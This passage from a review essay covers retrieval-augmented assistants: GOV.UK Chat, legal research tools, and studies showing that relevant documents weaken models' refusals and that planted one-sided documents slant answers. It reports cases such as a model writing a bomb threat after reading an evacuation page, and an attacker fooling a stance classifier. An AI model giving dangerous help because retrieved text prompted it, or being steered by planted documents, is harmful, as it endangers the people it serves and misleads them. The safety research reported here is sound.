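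In an earlier trial, the chatbot was faster and easier than browsing GOV.UK but only comparable to using the site's search box, according to the Government Digital Service record. The chatbot's main advantage was combining several pages in one answer. So people the chatbot doesn't help lose little, provided they think to search the site.

These figures come from the organisation that built the chatbot. In March, a minister told Parliament that the testing also included "independent evaluation", but gave no results from it (Lloyd, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). After the chatbot's quiet release that month, more than 7,800 people asked it over 15,000 questions by mid-May, and GDS reported that it performed at the same level as in the pilot. In August, the Government Digital Service's *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (2026) still described the tool as experimental. GDS planned to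 start testing ways to offer it on the website later in 2026.

### How general models do on the same subject

GDS also reports that its chatbot scores higher than popular consumer assistants on government questions, but its March results don't include the assistants' scores. An outside test, *The CitizenQuery Benchmark*, covers only general models. Majithia, Shinde and colleagues (2026) had a language model generate 22,066 questions and expected answers from GOV.UK pages. They then gave 7,355 of the questions to 11 models without any documents.

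The scoring method splits each answer into separate claims and compares them with the facts in the expected answer. Suppose the expected answer has 8 facts, and the model makes 12 claims, of which 6 match. Its precision is 6/12, or 0.5, and its recall is 6/8, or 0.75. The score combines the two as 2 × 0.5 × 0.75 / (0.5 + 0.75) = 0.6. A model therefore loses points both for leaving out expected facts and for adding claims that don't match them.

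In a study led by the Open Data Institute, a British research organisation, the models seldom declined to answer, said more than they needed to, and varied widely in quality from one question to the next. This makes them risky for someone with a single question about their own benefits, who can't tell whether they got one of the bad answers. The institute recommends keeping answers closely tied to authoritative sources such as GOV.UK. That is sensible, but the study didn't compare the same models with and without those sources, so it can't show how much the restriction helps.

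### Legal research tools

Legal research assistants are a harder test because their sources, though just as authoritative, are far more numerous and contradict each other as the law changes. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) compared GPT-4 with three products that answer from the legal databases of LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters. They wrote more than 200 questions, registered them before the test and checked the answers by hand. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support its claims.

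Lexis+ AI, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI all hallucinated less than GPT-4, but their rates were still between 17% and 33%. Lexis+ AI did best, answering 65% of the questions accurately. Westlaw's tool answered 42% accurately and hallucinated nearly twice as often as the other two. Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete answers, including refusals, to more than 60% of the questions.

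That last product often refused to answer, but its other answers were still unreliable. It gave complete answers to fewer than 40% of the questions and hallucinated on at least 17% of them all, so more than four in ten of its complete answers contained a hallucination. For Lexis+ AI, the figure is about one in five.

An authoritative database can mislead. In a preliminary trial, Lexis+ AI applied a standard for judging abortion laws that the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. The older decision is an official document, and a legal database has to keep it because lawyers need to trace how the law developed. Because the retriever looks for text similar to the question, an overruled case can match as well as the case that replaced it. GOV.UK has less of this problem because departments can replace old guidance.

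LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Even if every link leads to a real case, the case may not support the sentence that cites it.

Companies have since replaced the models behind such products, so these error rates are out of date. In October 2025, the testing company Vals AI compared three other legal tools, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage, with ChatGPT using web search. The four scored between 74% and 78% overall, and a group of lawyers scored 69%. ChatGPT was about as accurate as the specialist tools, which did better mainly at citing proper legal sources. The comparison didn't include LexisNexis or Thomson Reuters, so it can't show whether their products improved, but it suggests that a specialist legal database adds less to accuracy once a general model can search the web.

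### When the documents don't contain the answer

An assistant that relies on its documents has to detect when they don't contain enough to answer a question. Joren and colleagues studied this in their 2025 paper *Sufficient Context*, which calls retrieved text sufficient if it contains everything needed for a definite answer. If someone with £9,000 in savings asks whether they can claim a benefit, a retrieved page that explains that savings affect the claim without giving the limit is relevant but not sufficient.

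"Sufficient Context: A New Lens on Retrieval Augmented Generation Systems" compares how models answer when the retrieved text is sufficient to answer the question and when it isn't. A language model labeled the text for each question, and its labels matched those of human experts 93% of the time. Large models, including Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did well when the text was sufficient, but when it wasn't, they often gave a wrong answer instead of declining. Smaller models made mistakes or declined too often even with sufficient text.

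A model can give more wrong answers with incomplete documents than with none. Google's small model Gemma answered 10.2% of questions wrongly when it had no documents, usually declining to answer, and 66.1% when its documents didn't contain enough information. The researchers who tested it suspect that extra text makes a model more confident, even if the text doesn't answer the question.

An operator could have the system refuse every question its documents don't contain enough information to answer, but this would also block many correct answers, because models can sometimes fill the gap from built-in knowledge. The researchers instead combined a label for whether the documents were sufficient with the model's own confidence, and had the system decline when the two together suggested an error. Among the questions the system answered, this raised the share of correct answers by 2% to 10%.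 The models date from 2024, and newer ones may decline more reliably.

GOV.UK Chat's partial answers help users if they clearly mark which part of the question the guidance doesn't cover, but the model may mislead users by filling in that part with unsupported text. Asking the user to clarify should reduce this risk, since the few hallucinations in the 2023 pilot mostly followed ambiguous or inappropriate questions.

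### What an official source leaves out

The Government Digital Service (GDS) assesses the accuracy of its chatbot's answers by checking their facts against GOV.UK. If a department's guidance is wrong, an answer that repeats the mistake counts as accurate. GDS acknowledges in *GOV.UK has entered the chat* (2025) that the chatbot can only be as good as what departments publish.

The links let users check an answer against the guidance, but give them no other source for checking the guidance itself. In tests described in the Government Digital Service's *How we're designing GOV.UK Chat* (2024), some users saw no need to check because they believed that an answer from GOV.UK couldn't be wrong. After the agency redesigned the warnings, just under 80% of participants understood that the chatbot could make mistakes.

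Guidance also contains little criticism of the policy it explains. Even official critics, such as parliamentary committees and the National Audit Office, which examines government spending, publish on their own websites. A parent who asks GOV.UK Chat about a childcare scheme can learn how to apply, but probably won't learn of any long delays that auditors had found in it. This limit is reasonable for a service that helps people apply, and most users would expect it, but it would be a serious defect in a chatbot that people used to decide how to vote.

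The gap is more harmful when someone is in a dispute with the government. GOV.UK explains how to appeal a benefit decision, so the chatbot should be able to give the steps and the deadline. But GDS designed it not to give advice, so it shouldn't tell a claimant whether their case is strong or which evidence would persuade a tribunal. An advice charity such as Citizens Advice can do both. GDS has a fair reason for its rule, because someone could lose their income by following bad advice given under the government's name. The government would also be advising people on how to win a case against itself.

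Referring people to outside help would partly solve this problem. The launch announcement, *Millions to get faster, easier access to government support*, gives official tools as examples of signposting, such as a childcare calculator and a benefits eligibility checker. GDS also hopes to hand some users over to a department's own support staff. This would help with a lost password, but in a dispute it would send claimants back to the organisation that turned them down. A link to an independent adviser would be better, and easy to add, since the system already recognises requests for advice.

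Current ways of testing answers don't encourage such referrals. Majithia and colleagues adjusted their expected answers to avoid unnecessary referrals to other authorities, and they mark a model down for true statements that aren't in the expected answer. They also count an answer that presents two opposing perspectives as a failure to answer. These choices are defensible for testing whether models know the official rules, but a developer who trained a chatbot to score well on the test would teach it to leave out second opinions.

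A referral also helps only people who know they have a dispute. Someone who receives a letter demanding repayment of a benefit may ask only how to pay. A correct answer would explain the payment methods and link to the right page, but the person might never learn that they could contest the debt. To help them, the chatbot would have to mention that option without being asked.

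## Wikipedia as the safe corpus: three experiments

Checking every document in a corpus does not guarantee that a model's answers will be safe. Researchers have tested this with Wikipedia, which few people would call a dangerous source. They asked language models harmful questions, such as how to commit a crime or make a weapon, with and without relevant articles. Most of the models gave less safe answers when they had the articles.

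### Eleven models and an encyclopedia

An and colleagues were the first to report this, in April 2025. They asked 11 models 5,592 harmful questions, with and without articles from English Wikipedia. Eight of the 11 gave unsafe answers more often with the articles. *A Security Meta-Model for Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2026), a review of threats to RAG, cites this result as evidence that retrieval "reshapes rather than reduces risk".

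Meta's Llama-3-8B is the clearest example. It gave unsafe answers to 0.3% of the questions (about 17) without documents and 9.2% (about 514) with them. A developer who had tested it only without documents would have thought it almost perfectly safe.

Unsafe articles can't explain the whole increase, because An and colleagues judged 94.7% of the retrieved sets of articles to be safe. Even if the other 5.3% all led Llama-3-8B to unsafe answers, the model still gave unsafe answers to at least 3.9% of the questions, or about 218, after reading only safe articles.

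Not every model behaved like this. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had low rates of unsafe answers. Google's Gemma also looked safe, but mainly because it was bad at getting information out of documents. An operator wouldn't want that kind of safety, because the same weakness makes answers to harmless questions worse. That safety also disappears as models improve. In a later test (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026, *RAG-Safety-Bench*), the newer Gemma 3 answered 90% of harmless questions correctly when it had a document with the answer, and gave the dangerous answer to 75% of harmful questions when it had a document containing that answer.

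### Whether the article contains the answer

"Safe" is an imprecise label for an encyclopedia article. An article on a wartime bomb can be proper to publish and still list what was in the bomb. A reviewer could reasonably approve it, and a model could then copy the dangerous part. An experiment with "safe" articles therefore has to separate articles that contain the answer from those that only discuss the subject.

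Indira Saravanan and Fraser did this by choosing the articles themselves instead of relying on a retriever. They had a Claude model read Wikipedia articles and write harmful questions that the articles would help answer. It wrote 987, so Wikipedia does contain dangerous facts. They then asked five open models (ones anyone can download) 346 of the questions under four conditions. The table shows the percentage of questions for which each model gave at least part of the specific dangerous answer.

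| Model | No documents | An article with the answer | Articles on the topic, without the answer | Random articles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-3-12B | 25.7 | 74.9 | 8.7 | 2.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4 | 41.3 | 4.3 | 0.3 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 26.0 | 90.7 | 18.8 | 0.9 |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.4 | 41.0 | 12.7 | 3.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 15.9 | 82.9 | 17.3 | 2.3 |

Removing the articles that contain the answer lowers the average from 66% to 12%, which is below the 17% for models with no documents. This is the best evidence for curating a corpus for safety, and it applies even to a source as respectable as Wikipedia.

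Part of the fall below 17% may come from the instructions. The researchers told the models to use only their own knowledge when given no documents, and only the documents when given some. A model that followed the second instruction would not give a dangerous answer if the article didn't contain one.

Three automated judges also rated whether each reply was harmful, regardless of whether it was correct. Gemma, Llama and Ministral were about as safe with on-topic articles as with none, or safer. Phi was slightly less safe, though its rate of harmful replies was very low. Qwen was clearly less safe, which agrees with An and colleagues' finding. But the share of questions to which Qwen gave the specific dangerous answer rose only from 15.9% to 17.3%, so much of the extra harmful text probably lacked the fact the question asked for. That text could still have been useful to a criminal, since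 the judges found it harmful.

Testing models without documents is a poor way to choose one for a RAG system. By the judges' ratings, Phi was the safest of the five both with and without documents, but Qwen fell from third without documents to last when it had either an article with the answer or articles on the topic.

### Wikipedia compared with the open web

An operator's alternative to searching Wikipedia is usually searching the whole web, which contains far worse material, so Wikipedia ought to be the safer choice.

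Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) compared all three options in *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*, later published as *Information Retrieval Induced Safety Degradation in AI Agents*. They tested OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and four small open models set up as agents, which could decide for themselves whether to search.

Retrieval improved Llama 3.2's answers to ordinary factual questions, which another model graded from 1 to 5. On questions with answers in Wikipedia, the average grade rose from 2.15 without documents to 2.95 with them. On questions drawn from the wider web, it rose from 3.30 to 3.68 with the better of two web agents. Because the two sets of questions were different, these scores can't be compared to tell whether Wikipedia or the web gave better answers.

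Yu and colleagues used two existing tests for harmful requests, XSTest and SafeArena. The figures below are averages over the five models. The best possible safety score is 5. The Wikipedia and web agents in the table ran on the same software.

| What the model could search | XSTest requests refused | SafeArena requests refused | XSTest safety score | SafeArena safety score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
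| Nothing | 97% | 84% | 4.91 | 4.54 |
| Wikipedia | 80% | 63% | 4.53 | 3.96 |
| The open web | 78% | 61% | 4.58 | 3.81 |

Searching Wikipedia did no better than searching the web on XSTest, and at most slightly better on SafeArena. The two-point differences in refusals are too small to be meaningful. Nearly all the loss came from letting the model search at all.

Yu and colleagues gave Llama 3.2 a single Wikipedia article in one version of the experiment, and ran four rounds of searching with up to ten articles each in another. Refusals fell with the single article, and only a little further with the longer search. Passing the model fewer documents would therefore probably do very little to limit the damage.

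The paper's abstract also reports that agents with retrieval often behaved worse than "uncensored" models without it. These are copies of the open models with their tendency to refuse removed. The claim is true of some tests on stereotypes, but on harmful requests in the main experiment, the Wikipedia agents refused more often than the uncensored copies in all eight comparisons. Llama 3.2 did worse than its uncensored copy in an extra test with a retriever that matches passages by meaning, as many company RAG systems do. It refused only 36% of the SafeArena requests, compared with 82% for the ordinary model without documents and 54% for the uncensored one.

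The stereotype tests are harder to interpret, because refusing isn't always the better response. One question was whether men or women are more likely to be victims of domestic violence. When the model retrieved from Wikipedia, its answer emphasised female victims. Yu and colleagues present this as an example of bias, though they acknowledge that statistics support it. Someone asking the question might prefer that answer to a refusal.

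### Pages that warn against the act

If an article about a crime can make a model more willing to help with it, a curator might try to include only pages that argue against the crime. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) tested such pages in *Relevance as a Vulnerability*. They took 320 harmful requests from an existing safety test and collected up to five pages from the open web for each, 1,405 in total. A model graded each page from 1 (opposes the act) to 5 (supplies exactly what the request asked for). Eight open models then had to fetch a page and base their answer on it. GPT-4o scored each reply from 1 (full refusal) to 5 (full compliance).

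| What the model had read | Average harmfulness of the reply |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 1.80 |
| An unrelated page | 1.72 |
| A page opposing the act | 2.25 |
| A page discussing the act without helping | 2.73 |
| A page with some help | 2.71 |
| A page with substantial help | 2.71 |
| A page with everything requested | 2.91 |

Pages opposing the act raised the average harmfulness score of replies by 25%, from 1.80 to 2.25 on the five-point scale. The 25% is the change in that score, not in how many requests the models complied with. For all the relevant pages together, Nawal and colleagues give a more intuitive figure, the share of replies scoring 3 or more, which rose from 28.7% to 47.1%.

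The effect also varied widely between models. Scores rose by 37% on average for the four Qwen2.5 models after they read an opposing page, but by only 12% for the other four. Gemma's fell slightly, and the increases for Llama and the largest Qwen model weren't statistically reliable. This fits well with Indira Saravanan and Fraser's results, in which Qwen was also the exception.

The two studies' results differ more for pages that discuss an act without helping anyone do it. In Nawal and colleagues' experiment, such pages made all eight models more harmful, while in the Wikipedia experiment similar articles had little effect on most models. This may be because Nawal and colleagues didn't tell the models to use only the page. Their models also had to fetch the page with a tool, which increased harmfulness. Across all relevant pages, average harmfulness was 2.66 with the tool and 2.47 when the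 researchers pasted the text into the prompt, as an ordinary RAG system does.

The scores also suggest that removing explicit instructions from a corpus wouldn't make a model much less likely to try to help, since pages that only discuss an act raise harmfulness nearly as much as pages that contain everything requested. But removing the instructions can still make the help less useful. In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, the models gave far fewer of the specific dangerous answers when the articles didn't contain them.

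Nawal and colleagues also tested six commercial or larger models, and opposing pages made all six more harmful. The increases were mostly smaller, at 0.07 points for both Claude Sonnet and o4-mini, 0.09 for GPT-4, 0.22 for DeepSeek-V3, and 0.39 and 0.61 for two Gemini models. Without a page, Claude had refused everything, so it stayed very close to a perfect score even with one.

### Why relevant text has this effect

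One explanation is that safety training doesn't fully carry over to prompts that contain documents. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests mostly in ordinary conversation. When a model has documents to answer from, it may treat the request as a summarising task and give less weight to whether it should help. Yu and colleagues suggest this, and add that "retrieve and answer" instructions may compete with the safety instructions.

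Two results support the idea. Adding a reminder to consider ethics before searching and answering raised the Wikipedia agents' refusals from 80% to 85% on XSTest and from 63% to 72% on SafeArena, which recovered part of the loss. Nawal and colleagues also found that models gave less harmful replies if they fetched the page before they saw the harmful request, with the average harmfulness score falling from 2.66 to 2.44. A model seems more inclined to finish a harmful task once it has started by fetching a page for it.

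The length of the prompt can't be the main cause. Random articles also make a prompt long, but they produced the safest replies in Indira Saravanan and Fraser's experiment. Unrelated pages also returned Nawal and colleagues' models to roughly their normal level of safety. Yu and colleagues go too far when they describe the loss of safety as largely independent of what the model retrieves. Their agents searched for material related to each request, so the experiment was unlikely to show what irrelevant text would do.

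The other explanation is that the words on a relevant page may prompt the model to recall details it learned in training, since even a warning about a crime has to mention the crime. Nawal and colleagues traced the harmful details in the replies and found that many weren't on the page. When they hid the topic-specific words but left the warning in place, the models went back to refusing. In one case, a model that had refused to write a bomb threat wrote a detailed one after reading a fire warden's page about evacuating a building.

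Indira Saravanan and Fraser saw the same thing in Qwen. When asked about a chemical weapon, it said the articles didn't contain the information, then listed steps anyway. With random articles, it said the same thing and stopped. An and colleagues had already suggested that safe text could bring out unsafe knowledge, and these later experiments support this well, at least for some models. It can only happen if the model has already learned the material.

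This also explains why Llama-3-8B gave far more unsafe answers with relevant articles, even though with random ones it had almost perfectly obeyed the instruction to use only the documents. Random text is an easy test, so an operator checking whether a model sticks to its documents should use documents on the subject of the question.

The findings are partly reassuring for a narrow corpus. If someone asks a tax office's chatbot how to make a weapon, the retriever should find nothing relevant, and the model will probably behave as it did with random articles. The danger is greatest when questions concern the corpus's own subject. A hospital's leaflets may discuss overdoses to prevent them, and a retriever would return those pages to a patient asking how to take one. In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Ministral and Qwen gave more harmful answers about suicide and self-harm when an article contained the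 requested information.

Adding documents can make a reply worse even when it remains safe. One question asked what method a particular book described for causing fatal car accidents. Without documents, Phi refused because the request was harmful and suggested where to find support. With random articles about gardening, it replied only that the documents didn't mention the book. Both replies withhold the method, but someone in distress needs the suggestions for support, which the second leaves out.

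### How much the scores can show

Most of the models in these experiments were small. Yu and colleagues' four open models had 3 to 7 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns during training), and Nawal and colleagues' eight main models had 3 to 32 billion. Leading commercial models are generally thought to be much larger.

Size appears to help. Yu and colleagues compared four versions of Gemma with and without Wikipedia:

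| Size of Gemma, in parameters | XSTest refusals without documents | With Wikipedia | SafeArena refusals without documents | With Wikipedia |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 billion | 99% | 68% | 82% | 24% |
| 4 billion | 99% | 78% | 90% | 59% |
| 12 billion | 99% | 87% | 92% | 57% |
| 27 billion | 100% | 94% | 91% | 70% |

The gap persists at every model size, as Yu and colleagues emphasise, but it shrinks as models get larger, from 31 points to 6 on XSTest and from 58 to 21 on SafeArena. This trend gives some reason to expect a smaller effect in the largest models, though projecting it that far would be guesswork.

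Another weakness is the reliance on automated judges to classify replies as unsafe. The three judges in *RAG-Safety-Bench* often disagreed. One flagged 0.2% of the replies about fraud as unsafe, and another flagged 16.2%. For explosives, the rates ranged from 24% to 34%. The overall pattern was similar with every judge, so comparisons between conditions are more trustworthy than any single percentage. Nawal and colleagues had two people rescore 400 replies, and the people agreed with GPT-4o nearly as well as they agreed with each other.

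These tests also measure how models respond to harmful requests. Yu and colleagues gave Llama 3.2 a separate set of 250 harmless prompts, and web access made no significant difference to its safety score. Most users of a library or government chatbot will therefore never encounter the problem. It matters to the operator because a few users will ask for something harmful, and the answer will appear to have a respectable source.

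### Protection beyond the choice of documents

Automatically screening pages before they enter the corpus worked badly. Nawal and colleagues ran Llama Guard, a content filter from Meta, over their collection. It flagged only 39% of the pages that supplied everything requested, and wrongly flagged 19% of the pages opposing the act.

The same filter worked much better on the model's replies, cutting the share of requests that got a harmful reply from 47.1% to 5.1%, compared with 3.6% for models without a page. It also wrongly flagged 21% to 25% of acceptable replies. All the requests in this test were harmful, so that figure doesn't measure how many ordinary users the filter would block, but it is high enough that an operator should test the filter on ordinary requests.

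Filtering on the request and the page together was more promising. It blocked 86% of the harmful pairs and none of the 488 harmless ones. However, the filter responded mostly to the request and did much worse when the request looked innocent, so it could miss someone who hides their purpose.

Training the model for search is a deeper remedy. *SafeSearch* (2025) describes a method that rewards a model for helpfulness as well as safety, because a model can learn to be safe by refusing too much. On 300 prompts from a test of excessive refusal, the trained model refused fewer than 15%. A version trained without the helpfulness reward refused more than twice as often.

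*COMPASS* (2026), which presents a competing training method, compares training with filtering. Agents that filtered their documents gave harmful replies 33.8% of the time, compared with 22.4% for agents trained with SafeSearch and 16.3% for those trained with COMPASS. The difference between the two training methods deserves some caution because the comparison comes from COMPASS's developers.

### What is known about newer models

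The evidence on more recent commercial models is indirect. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) tested models on harmful requests that combine text and images, with and without tools, but the tools weren't document retrievers as in the Wikipedia experiments. Every model refused less often when it had tools. For Claude Opus 4.6, which refused most often without tools, the share of requests it failed to refuse rose from 13.6% to 18.1%. This suggests that a newer model with good safety training can still become less safe when its task involves more than answering a question.

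*Search Engines Never Say No*, a second paper from October 2026, tested how newer models respond when a search tool declines to return results and explains why. The explanation made Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Qwen3 models much more likely to say they couldn't answer, and cut invented answers by 84%. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 tended to answer from memory instead. For these two, the paper recommends putting the instruction to stop in the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) rather than in the search result.

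The results of that test show that a limited corpus still doesn't confine a current model to its contents. They don't show that either model gives dangerous answers, because the questions were unanswerable rather than harmful. If Opus 5.5 refuses a harmful question after a failed search, it will be because of its safety training, since the lack of documents wouldn't stop it from answering.

Nobody appears to have published an experiment like An and colleagues' on the leading models of late 2026. Outsiders who try one risk being banned by the providers, which is why Indira Saravanan and Fraser tested no commercial models. Their questions would have broken the providers' terms of service. They made their benchmark freely available for research and asked people with internal access to commercial models to run it and publish the results.

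## Disputed political questions: balancing the documents

An assistant can give a one-sided answer without stating anything false. Suppose someone asks whether the government should raise the minimum wage, and every document the retriever returns is about job losses. The documents and the answer may all be accurate, but the person won't learn that a higher minimum wage also lifts some families out of poverty. Because fact-checking doesn't catch this, researchers have started to measure slant and to control how many documents from each side reach the model.

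### True documents, slanted answers

A few true sentences can be enough to change a model's answer. In *Can One-sided Arguments Lead to Response Change in Large Language Models?*, Cisneros-Velarde (2026) asked five models 30 questions about history, politics and religion, first alone and then with three to seven one-sentence arguments for one side, which he had checked for false information. When the models had to answer yes or no, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b gave the answer the arguments favoured to 4 questions without the arguments and 18 with them. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B went from 3 to 13, but Mistral 7B only from 0 to 3. Arguments taken from other questions had less effect, so the models were responding to the content and not just to pressure.

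*Factual Yet One-Sided* (Yang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested the same weakness in a full RAG system, using 210 questions on 42 disputed topics, such as voting machines and over-the-counter birth control. The corpus of about 52,000 documents included arguments for and against each proposal from the website ProCon. The researchers then added two to seven documents per topic, all on the same side, which a language model had written from ProCon's material. Two people checked 252 of the 588 added documents and judged every one one-sided but supported by its sources.

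At the highest dose, the added documents made up an average of 18.9% of the ProCon documents on each topic, but under 1% of the whole corpus.

To measure the effect, Yang and colleagues had a separate model classify each answer as supporting the proposal (+1), neutral (0) or opposing it (−1). The stance score is the average of these values. If a system gives ten answers, of which five support the proposal, three are neutral and two oppose it, the score is:

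(5 × 1 + 3 × 0 + 2 × −1) / 10 = +0.3

The score excludes refusals, because counting them as 0 would make a system that refused everything look perfectly neutral. It can show a lean in one direction across many questions, but not whether any particular answer is balanced. Ten neutral answers score 0, but so do five supporting answers and five opposing ones, even if all ten are completely one-sided.

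With the original corpus, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored +0.04, which means nine more supporting answers than opposing ones. After the researchers added seven supporting documents per topic, it scored +0.37, or 78 more supporting answers than opposing ones. Seven opposing documents per topic produced a score of −0.33. Even two documents per topic detectably moved the score in either direction.

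Four other models, from DeepSeek, Google, Meta and Moonshot, also shifted towards the added documents. Google's Gemma was the least affected by opposing documents, at −0.10, while the other three scored between −0.31 and −0.42.

On average, the researchers had added fewer than two of the five documents that Claude received. Someone can therefore slant an assistant's answers without crowding out documents from the other side. As in the Wikipedia experiments on harmful requests, approving each document separately didn't make the answers acceptable. The instructions to answer directly from the documents, and not to refuse or complain that the evidence was thin, probably increased the effect.

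### A quota of two, two and one

Yang and colleagues' remedy is to fix the mix of the five documents that the model receives:

1. The retriever ranks 50 documents.
2. A small classifier labels the top 20 as supporting, opposing or neutral on the question.
3. The system takes the two highest-ranked supporting documents, the two highest-ranked opposing ones and the highest-ranked neutral one, searching down to rank 50 if it runs short.
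4. If it still has fewer than five, it fills the gap with the next documents in the ranking, whatever their side.
5. The model receives the five documents with a warning that they may be unbalanced and an instruction to weigh the strongest evidence on each side.

The method doesn't need to identify which documents an attacker planted, or to judge whether any of them is true. These are Claude's stance scores at the highest dose:

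| What the model received | Supporting documents added | Opposing documents added |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The top five documents | +0.373 | −0.325 |
| The top five, with the warning | +0.256 | −0.291 |
| The balanced five | +0.153 | +0.038 |
| The balanced five, with the warning | +0.024 | +0.019 |

The quota accounted for most of the improvement. A warning can make a model more cautious about the documents it has, but it can't add an argument that is missing from all of them. The full method also brought the other four models within 0.07 of zero, though Gemma's improvement on opposing documents was too small to be certain.

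Choosing documents for variety was a poor substitute for the quota, since five documents can make five different arguments for the same side. Yang and colleagues tried a standard method that avoids passages too similar to those already chosen. It passed slightly fewer of the added documents to the model than the quota did, but when those documents opposed the proposals, the score was still −0.148.

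The quota may be worth using even when nobody is attacking the corpus. With no added documents, a grading model rated the answers' coverage of the relevant arguments at 4.5 out of 5 with the full method and 4.0 without it, and its accuracy ratings showed no clear change. Two people who graded 50 pairs of answers also preferred the balanced ones on coverage, by a smaller margin.

The method sometimes failed to balance the documents. On over-the-counter birth control, the classifier found no neutral document in the top 50, so the system used a third supporting one instead. Such shortages affected 10 of 420 cases, all on two topics.

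In the other, more worrying failure, two documents supported electronic voting machines by attacking online voting. The classifier detected the hostile language but not its target, so it labelled both as opposing voting machines. The model therefore received four supporting documents, one neutral document and none that opposed the machines. The researchers had planted all four supporting documents, whereas the model had received three planted ones before the quota. An attacker who knew how the classifier worked could write documents this way on purpose.

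With supporting documents added, at least one of the five chosen documents had the wrong label for 64 of the 210 questions. The average slant still stayed small, but the answer to any one question could be more slanted than the average.

### What a model keeps from each side

Giving a model documents from every side doesn't guarantee that it will use them evenly. Lai, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can RAG-Based QA Stay Neutral?* with 1,907 questions about American news. For each question, the model received three short articles on the same story, one each from left-leaning, centre and right-leaning sources. Each article alone contained enough to answer the question.

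The researchers broke answers based on each article into about 71,400 single facts. They looked for facts that appeared on only one side and might sway a reader through selection or emphasis, and found about 5,200. These slanted facts can be perfectly true. If the right-leaning article supplies four of them and the model's answer repeats two, the model has reproduced 50% of the right's slanted facts. The table gives this percentage for the four main models and three of the newer, larger ones:

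| Model | Questions | Left | Centre | Right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-7B | 1,907 | 56.5 | 52.4 | 54.2 |
| Llama-2-7B | 1,907 | 55.2 | 56.5 | 59.6 |
| Qwen2-7B | 1,907 | 60.2 | 60.3 | 61.2 |
| TxGemma-9B | 1,907 | 48.7 | 48.5 | 51.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 500 | 46.3 | 50.5 | 53.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 500 | 54.3 | 65.6 | 61.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 500 | 50.8 | 65.1 | 63.5 |

Lai and colleagues conclude that the four main models favour slanted facts from the right over those from the centre. All four differ in that direction, but by only 0.9 to 3.1 points, and the margin of error for each model includes zero. DeepSeek repeated the left's slanted facts most often. This evidence does not justify describing any of the four as right-leaning.

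The newer models differ more. All six tested repeated the left's slanted facts least often, and for Qwen3-32B the gap was about 13 points or more. But every model received the left-leaning article first and the right-leaning one last, so the pattern might come from the order of the articles rather than their politics. Shuffling them would be an easy way to check, and an operator who uses a quota should probably shuffle its five documents too.

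The researchers then tried to make the answers more neutral. Giving Qwen2-7B a short neutrality instruction cut the share of slanted facts in its answers from 10% to 6.7%. It also cut coverage, the share of all unslanted facts that appeared in the answers, from 54% to 43%. The strongest method trained the model on pairs of answers, rewarding the one that repeated fewer slanted facts. This cut the slanted share to 2.4%, but coverage fell to 21%.

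A model trained this way can avoid slanted facts by learning to recognise them, which is hard even for people, or, more easily, by leaving out facts of every kind. Lai and colleagues describe the result as "say less, say neutral". They also report that the trained models repeated a larger share of each side's slanted facts than before. This is hard to reconcile with their finding that the answers contained fewer facts and a smaller proportion of slanted ones, so the fall in coverage is the more reliable result.

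A shorter answer may not be better for the user. Someone who asks about a disputed election and gets two bland sentences misses most of what the three articles contained.

### Slant from the retriever and the model

The retriever can add a slant even when the corpus is balanced. For *Retrieval Sensitivity to Identity Signals in Queries*, Tang, Deas and colleagues (2026) built a collection of about 17,000 news articles, with equal numbers from left-leaning and right-leaning sources. They had a model write 3,723 pairs of questions. The questions in each pair concerned the same aspect of the same story, but one suggested a left-leaning asker and the other a right-leaning one. In a pair about the economics of a higher minimum wage, for example, one question was how it would help low-income workers and the other was what it would cost small businesses.

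All six retrievers tended to return articles from the asker's own side. The researchers scored each list of ten articles by subtracting the number of left-leaning articles from the number of right-leaning ones and dividing by ten. On average, the right-leaning question in a pair got a list that leaned further right by 0.023 to 0.045, depending on the retriever. That is a net difference of roughly a quarter to half an article per list, too small to notice in a single answer. The same tendency appeared with 2,552 real questions from Reddit, although differences in vocabulary could explain it for some retrievers.

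This kind of retriever bias is real but weak, at least when the question is only mildly loaded. The same six retrievers also ranked the correct doctor's reply lower when the researchers rewrote health questions with features of African American Language. This makes a good answer harder for the asker to find, whatever their politics.

The language model adds a slant of its own. In *Mitigating Bias in RAG*, Kim, Springer and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between a liberal and a conservative statement on political questions. On a scale from −1 (always liberal) to +1 (always conservative), Llama 3.1 405B scored −0.81 without documents and −0.47 with an ordinary retriever. The researchers then trained a series of retrievers with different slants and found that the answers shifted roughly in proportion to the retriever's slant.

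Models usually didn't give neutral answers when the retriever was neutral. To answer neutrally, Mistral 7B needed a retriever that leaned conservative by 0.53, while Llama 3.1 405B needed a conservative lean of only 0.04 and one version of Gemma needed a slight liberal lean. These are older models, and a forced choice between two statements exaggerates slant compared with an answer that can mention both. Operators still face an awkward choice, because balanced documents may produce slanted answers, and the slanted documents that would correct them would look like bias to anyone who checked the sources. The correction would also stop working if the operator changed models.

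Training data is a likely source of the models' slant. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, sampled the training data of three open models and found between 1.7 and 6.3 times as many left-leaning documents as right-leaning ones, though the great majority were neither. Across eight policy issues, the positions in the data correlated strongly with those the models expressed, though this doesn't prove that the data caused the slant.

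### Who decides which side a document is on

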